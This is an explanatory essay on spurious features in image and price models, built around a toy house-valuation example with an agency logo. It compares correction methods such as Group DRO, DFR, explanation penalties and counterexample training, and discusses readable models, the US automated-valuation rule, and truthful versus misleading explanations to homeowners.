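The picture is written as a sum of patterns d from a list, each multiplied by a weight α, plus a remainder. After attributing the prediction to the patterns, the developer can remove a suspicious one, such as a logo, before the picture reaches the model. Schnake and colleagues argue that this stops the model from using the same cue through another internal route. But any part of the logo that the listed patterns don't capture stays in the remainder, so the developer should still compare estimates for photographs with and without the logo.

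Another method removes the direction that represents the watermark inside the network. It sets every picture's score along that direction to the average score of pictures without a watermark. If the developer finds the direction by comparing all pictures that have a watermark with all pictures that don't, it will also capture house size, and removing it will remove size too. To avoid this, the developer has to compare pictures of houses of the same size, which requires some pictures of large houses without a watermark.

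### Adding sales that break the pattern

Those houses can also correct the model directly. Any linear model of the toy market has the form c + aA + bB, where A is the floor area and B is 1 if there is a watermark. To fit the past sales, it must satisfy two equations:

- Small houses: c + 100a = 300
- Large houses with a watermark: c + 200a + b = 500

Two equations can't determine three unknowns, which is why Size, Watermark and Mixed all fit. Now add some houses of 200 square metres without a watermark, sold at 500:

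- Large houses without a watermark: c + 200a = 500

Comparing this with the second equation gives b = 0. Subtracting the first equation gives 100a = 200, so a = 2 and c = 100. The only linear model left is 100 + 2A, the Size model.

A more flexible model could still use the watermark. The Either model, which returns 500 for a large area or a watermark, also prices the new houses correctly. The developer needs a small house with a watermark that sold for 300 to rule it out. Two sizes and one suspicious yes-or-no feature give four combinations to cover, and five such features would give 64.

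A few examples of each kind that breaks a spurious pattern may not be enough to stop a neural network from relying on it, because the network can memorise them. Delzer and Bender trained networks on nine sets of pictures with strong spurious correlations. Eight of the sets had 800 training pictures, with eight in each rare group that broke the pattern. In seven of the nine sets, the network classified every training picture correctly, including the rare ones, but its accuracy on new pictures from the worst group ranged from 1% to 42%.

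Real sales that break the pattern may also be hard to find. The IAAO standard allows independent appraisals as substitutes when there are too few sales, so a developer could pay an appraiser to value large houses without a logo. The appraiser shouldn't see the model's estimates first.

### Giving rare houses more weight

If there are only a few exceptions, the developer can make them count for more. Suppose the recorded floor areas are so unreliable that the Size model misprices every house by 50. In the earlier set of 100 houses, the Watermark model misprices only the five large houses without a watermark, by 200 each. The average squared error is 2,500 for Size and 2,000 for Watermark, so a developer choosing by this measure would take Watermark.

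Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains the model to reduce the error of whichever group it handles worst. The worst group's average squared error is 2,500 for Size and 40,000 for Watermark, so Size is better by this criterion. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) is quicker because it retrains only the network's last layer, using equal numbers of examples from every group. It assumes that the earlier layers already detect the right features but the last layer gives them too little weight.

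Both methods require someone to record which houses have a watermark. They can also fail if the network has memorised the exceptions, because its training error on them is then close to zero and giving them extra weight changes little. Delzer and Bender think this is why DFR often had little effect in their tests. They had to retrain the last layer on pictures already used to train the network, although DFR's inventors recommend keeping separate ones for this step.

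### Penalising the wrong reason

In 2017 Andrew Ross and two colleagues proposed a method called "right for the right reasons". An expert marks the inputs that shouldn't matter, and training adds a penalty when the model's output responds to them. For a linear model of the toy market, calibration would minimise

Σ (price − estimate)² + λb²

where b is the watermark's coefficient and λ sets the size of the penalty. Size, Watermark and Mixed all have zero error on the past sales, but only Size also has zero penalty. So the penalty leads to Size even without any sales that break the pattern, because the expert has supplied the information that the sales lack.

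But the penalty applies only to the inputs the expert marked. Suppose the agency also includes a floor plan in each of its listings, and F is 1 if a listing has one. The model 200 + A + 100F fits every past sale and incurs no penalty, yet it is the Mixed model with a different spurious feature.

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, make this objection in general terms. They argue that penalising a model for wrong reasons doesn't necessarily teach it the right ones, and that stating the right reason is easier than listing every possible mistake. They also object that the penalty relies on attributions, which may not reflect what the network uses, and that the two parts of the total can pull the weights in opposite directions, so training slows down or ends at a poor compromise. They consider it simpler and more effective to remove the spurious feature from the data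 if the developer already knows what it is.

Their own method shows the network the right region. An expert marks that region, such as the beak that distinguishes two similar species of bird. Training then alternates between improving the predictions and adjusting an added layer so that the features the network extracts from the whole picture resemble those it extracts from the marked region alone.

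They tested whether the networks had learned the intended rule by changing everything else. Networks that had learned to tell drawings of foxes from drawings of cats, which differ in the shape of the head, had to classify the heads without the bodies. Networks that had learned which way triangles point had to do the same for pentagons cut from triangles. These are average accuracies over 30 networks, for training sets with equal numbers of each class:

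| Training set | Labels only | Ross's penalty | Right region shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 foxes and cats | 58.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| 500 foxes and cats | 76.4% | 79.5% | 89.0% |
| 50 triangles | 71.3% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| 100 triangles | 67.3% | 60.5% | 85.5% |

The penalty helped a little with foxes and cats but did harm with triangles. Networks trained on the same 50 foxes and cats agreed on 56% of new pictures when given only labels, and on 93% when shown the right region.

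This small workshop study used simple drawings, one pair of bird species and small networks, so it doesn't show that penalties fail in general. Tao and Shokri also acknowledge that their method can't force a network to use only the right reasons. Showing a price model the floor area would make it more likely to use the floor area, but it might still add to the price for the logo.

### Training on generated counterexamples

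Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) can find spurious features that nobody has marked. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a picture and use a second model to generate a slightly altered version that changes the classifier's answer.
2. Ask a teacher, such as a human expert, whether the right answer has really changed.
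3. If it hasn't, add the altered picture to the training data with the original answer.
4. Retrain the classifier and repeat if necessary.

For the Watermark model, the procedure would start with a large house priced at 500 and look for a small change that lowers the price to 300. Removing the watermark does this. An appraiser would say that the house is still worth 500, so the training data would gain the case missing from the equations above, a house of 200 square metres without a watermark, priced at 500. For the Size model, the change would be a smaller floor area, and the appraiser would agree that the price should fall.

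The method therefore works even when no past sale is an exception to the pattern. It needs a teacher who knows the subject but doesn't have to know about the spurious feature in advance. When Bender and colleagues replaced the teacher with random answers, the classifier did no better than guessing, so the improvement depends on the teacher's knowledge, not just on having more pictures.

CFKD also depends heavily on the generator. On artificial pictures in which the background was the spurious feature, the uncorrected network scored 51.1%. CFKD raised this to 94.5% with its usual generator but didn't change it with an older one. On pictures of tissue samples, two of the three older generators made the network worse.

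### How the corrections compare

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a comparison of five correction methods on five collections of pictures:

- Squares: the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background.
- Smiling faces: the spurious feature is how opaque an added watermark is.
- Blond hair: the spurious feature is gender.
- Breast cancer in tissue samples: the spurious feature is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
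- Growth stage of egg follicles from rats: the spurious feature is size, which goes with the stage but doesn't define it.

They made two versions of each of the first four, which gives nine tests. In one version, 98% of the pictures in each class followed the pattern. In the other, only one class had a rare group. They measured accuracy separately in the four groups (each class, with and without the spurious feature) and averaged the four figures. These are the averages over all nine tests, when the methods that need group labels had correct ones:

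| Correction | Average group accuracy | Tests in which it came first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | – |
| Retrain the last layer on balanced groups (DFR) | 68.8% | 1 |
| Improve the worst group (Group DRO) | 71.3% | 0 |
| Remove the feature's direction inside the network | 75.2% | 0 |
| Penalise the response to that direction | 78.9% | 2 |
| Train on generated counterexamples (CFKD) | 84.1% | 6 |

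The penalty in this comparison is a later variant of Ross's idea, applied inside the network. It did much better than the original did in Tao and Shokri's experiments, but was very sensitive to its settings.

The comparison doesn't independently confirm the counterexample method's lead, because Delzer and Bender both helped to develop the method, and its scores on the five tests shared with the 2025 paper are identical to that paper's, to the decimal place. The teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which a developer with a biased collection usually doesn't have. A human expert could replace the network, but would have to judge several altered pictures for every original.

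The other methods also had the advantage of correct group labels. When Delzer and Bender tried to obtain the labels automatically by clustering heatmaps, as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done with the horse pictures, they got usable labels in only five of the nine tests. With these labels, the penalty's score on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

It was also hard to tell which corrected version of a network was best. In most tests, the validation data had only two pictures from each rare group, so a version could score highest by classifying two pictures correctly by chance. This problem was worst for methods with many settings to adjust.

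Simple methods did much better when there were more exceptions. On the follicle collection, which had at least 93 training pictures in every group, DFR scored 82.7% and the counterexample method scored 83.9%. A developer who can find a hundred large houses without a logo may therefore not need the more complicated methods. All nine tests used one type of network on two-class picture problems with one known spurious feature, so the ranking may not hold for tables of house sales.

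Even the best correction, training on counterexamples, often left a serious weakness. The worst group's accuracy was about 52% or lower in four of the nine tests. On one version of the tissue samples, it fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, and Delzer and Bender couldn't explain why. So a corrected model needs the same tests as a new one, on counterexamples that weren't used to correct it.

### Choosing a readable model instead

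The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in 2019. She argued that when a decision has serious consequences, people should build models they can read instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. In her view, a separate explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it would be the same as the model and nobody would need the black box. She also denied that readability generally makes models less accurate. For tables whose columns have a clear meaning, she thought careful work on the data usually lets a simple model do about as well as a complicated one.

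Her first argument is too strong if it applies to every explanation. The statement "Removing the logo would lower this estimate by 100" can be exactly true of a black box even though it doesn't describe the rest of the model. But a homeowner or auditor has to know to ask about the logo, whereas they would see it in a short formula.

The main argument on the other side is accuracy, and the evidence from property valuation is mixed. In Kim and colleagues' study of flats in Gangnam, the random forest's mean error was less than half the linear regression's, a difference of more than 50 million won on a flat of average price. Kucklick found a much smaller gain from using a network to add information from photographs to a hedonic regression. With the better of the two networks, the mean error fell by 3.4%. The paper's headline improvement of up to 5.4% is in root mean squared error, which gives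 large errors extra weight.

Both comparisons may exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model, because they used very simple formulas. Kucklick's baseline had no interactions, so an extra bedroom added the same percentage to the price everywhere. A readable model can include a few interactions, or a curve for each feature instead of a straight line. Neither study shows how much of the gap such a model would close.

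A readable model can still use a spurious feature, as the Mixed model shows, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that seeing the coefficients didn't help people catch a model's mistakes. But a readable model is easy to correct, because the developer can delete one term and see exactly how the others change. A sensible approach is to build the readable model first and use a black box only if it improves accuracy enough to matter for the intended use, including on houses that break the usual patterns. If the improvement disappears on those houses, it may have come from a shortcut.

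### What the US rule requires

Six US federal agencies, including the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), issued a joint rule on automated valuation models (AVMs) in August 2024. It took effect on October 1, 2025 (FHFA, *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*, 2024). According to CFPB's page of the same title, the rule applies to mortgage originators, and to secondary market issuers that turn mortgages into securities, when they use an AVM to value a consumer's main home as collateral for a mortgage. By that description, it doesn't apply to tax assessments or to estimates on public websites.

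MortgageOrb's *Federal Agencies* lists the five standards. Companies must have policies and controls designed to

1. ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates,
2. protect against the manipulation of data,
3. avoid conflicts of interest,
4. require random sample testing and reviews, and
5. comply with nondiscrimination laws.

The first four come from the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, and the agencies added the one on discrimination, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Final Rule on Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*. The rule lets each company work out the details based on its size and risks, National Mortgage News reports in *Automated appraisal valuation rules finalized*.

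None of the five standards mentions reasons or explanations. A lender could test the Watermark model on a random sample, find 95% of the estimates within 10% of the sale price, and conclude that it had a high level of confidence in the estimates. A random sample is poorly suited to finding this fault because it contains exceptions only as often as they occur in the market.

Two of the standards may still require a lender to find out which features a model uses. A lender can hardly protect against manipulation without knowing that a pasted logo raises the estimate. And if estimates are lower in mostly Black districts, the lender needs to know which inputs produce the difference to judge whether the model complies with the law. But the five standards don't entitle the homeowner to this information.

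Before the agencies finished the rule, Brookings had called for broader measures, including giving more information to the people affected, guaranteeing independent evaluations and regulating the AVMs on public websites.

The IAAO standard comes much closer to requiring reasons. Transparency is the first principle it lists, and it says documentation should be available to explain and support the model's results. It also says that the model's form should follow recognised appraisal principles and that choosing the features takes in-depth knowledge of appraisal as well as statistics. The Watermark model would fail on those grounds even if its predictions were perfect, because no appraisal principle connects a logo with value. The difference makes sense because IAAO's members include tax assessors, who have to defend their valuations to taxpayers.

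However, the IAAO standard, which explicitly covers reasons, is voluntary, and national or local law takes precedence over it. The binding rule for US mortgage lenders focuses on accuracy and controls. A lender can adopt both with little trouble.

### Accepting, restricting or rejecting the model

Whether to use the model depends on how far the spurious feature moves the estimates, whether the lender can recognise the affected houses, what the valuation is for, and what the alternatives are. There is no good reason to keep the feature if deleting it doesn't reduce accuracy. If accuracy falls, the feature probably carries information about something that matters, and the developer should try to measure that directly. For example, if a logo improves the estimates because the recorded floor areas are unreliable, that is a reason to have a surveyor measure the houses.

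A lender can reasonably accept a model if changing the suspicious feature hardly moves its estimates and the model is about as accurate on houses that break the pattern as on the rest. The test has to include enough houses that break the pattern. If none of 60 has an error above 10%, the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all such houses would have an error that large. The lender should also set an end date for its acceptance, because the agency may change its habits and the provider may change the model.

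Restricting a model to certain houses makes sense when the lender can identify the risky ones from their records. The Mixed model correctly prices small houses without a logo and large houses with one. It undervalues a large house without a logo by 100 and overvalues a small house with one by 100. A lender could use the model for the houses it prices correctly and send the others to an appraiser. Overvaluing is the more dangerous mistake for a lender, who would lend 320 on a house worth 300 at a limit of 80% of the estimate.

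If the spurious feature is hard to see, such as the contrast of a photograph, the lender can compare the model with a readable one and send a house to an appraiser when the two estimates differ by more than, say, 10%. This won't catch houses on which both models make the same mistake. The lender also has to record how many houses it sends to an appraiser, because a model that works only on the easiest half of the market may not be worth its price.

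The lender should reject the model if it can't separate the affected houses from the rest, if sellers can easily change the feature, or if the law forbids using it. It should also reject a model whose provider won't allow the tests, since the lender then has no way to tell whether any of these conditions applies.

A tax authority has less freedom to restrict a model's use instead of rejecting it, because it owes each homeowner a proper reason for their tax bill. It should reject the Mixed model even if the logo has never produced a wrong valuation, particularly when the Size model is available and just as accurate.

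### Two explanations for a homeowner

Suppose a lender uses the Mixed model in the meantime, and the owner of a large house with a watermark asks how it arrived at $500,000. Here are two possible replies:

| Truthful | Misleading |
|---|---|
| Our model values your house at $500,000. It starts at $200,000 for every house and adds $1,000 for each of your 200 square metres, which comes to $200,000. It adds the last $100,000 because your photographs carry an estate agency's logo. The logo doesn't make your house more valuable. In past sales, houses with this logo were larger, and the model partly uses the logo as a sign of size. Without it, the estimate would be $400,000. You can ask us for an appraiser's valuation. | Our model values your house at $500,000, which is $100,000 more than the average for the area. Your house has 200 square metres, 50 more than average, and larger houses sell for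 more. |

Every statement in the misleading reply is true, but the reply omits the logo, so the owner may conclude that the extra 50 square metres account for the whole $100,000. In the Mixed model, they account for only half. An owner who added another 50 square metres because of this reply would expect the estimate to rise by $100,000, but it would rise by $50,000. If she then changed to an agency that doesn't use a logo, the estimate would fall by $100,000, and she couldn't tell why from the reply.

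A reviewer could expose the omission by rerunning the model without the logo. If the model were a neural network, the same test would provide the $400,000 figure for the truthful reply, but the lender could no longer list every amount that made up the price.
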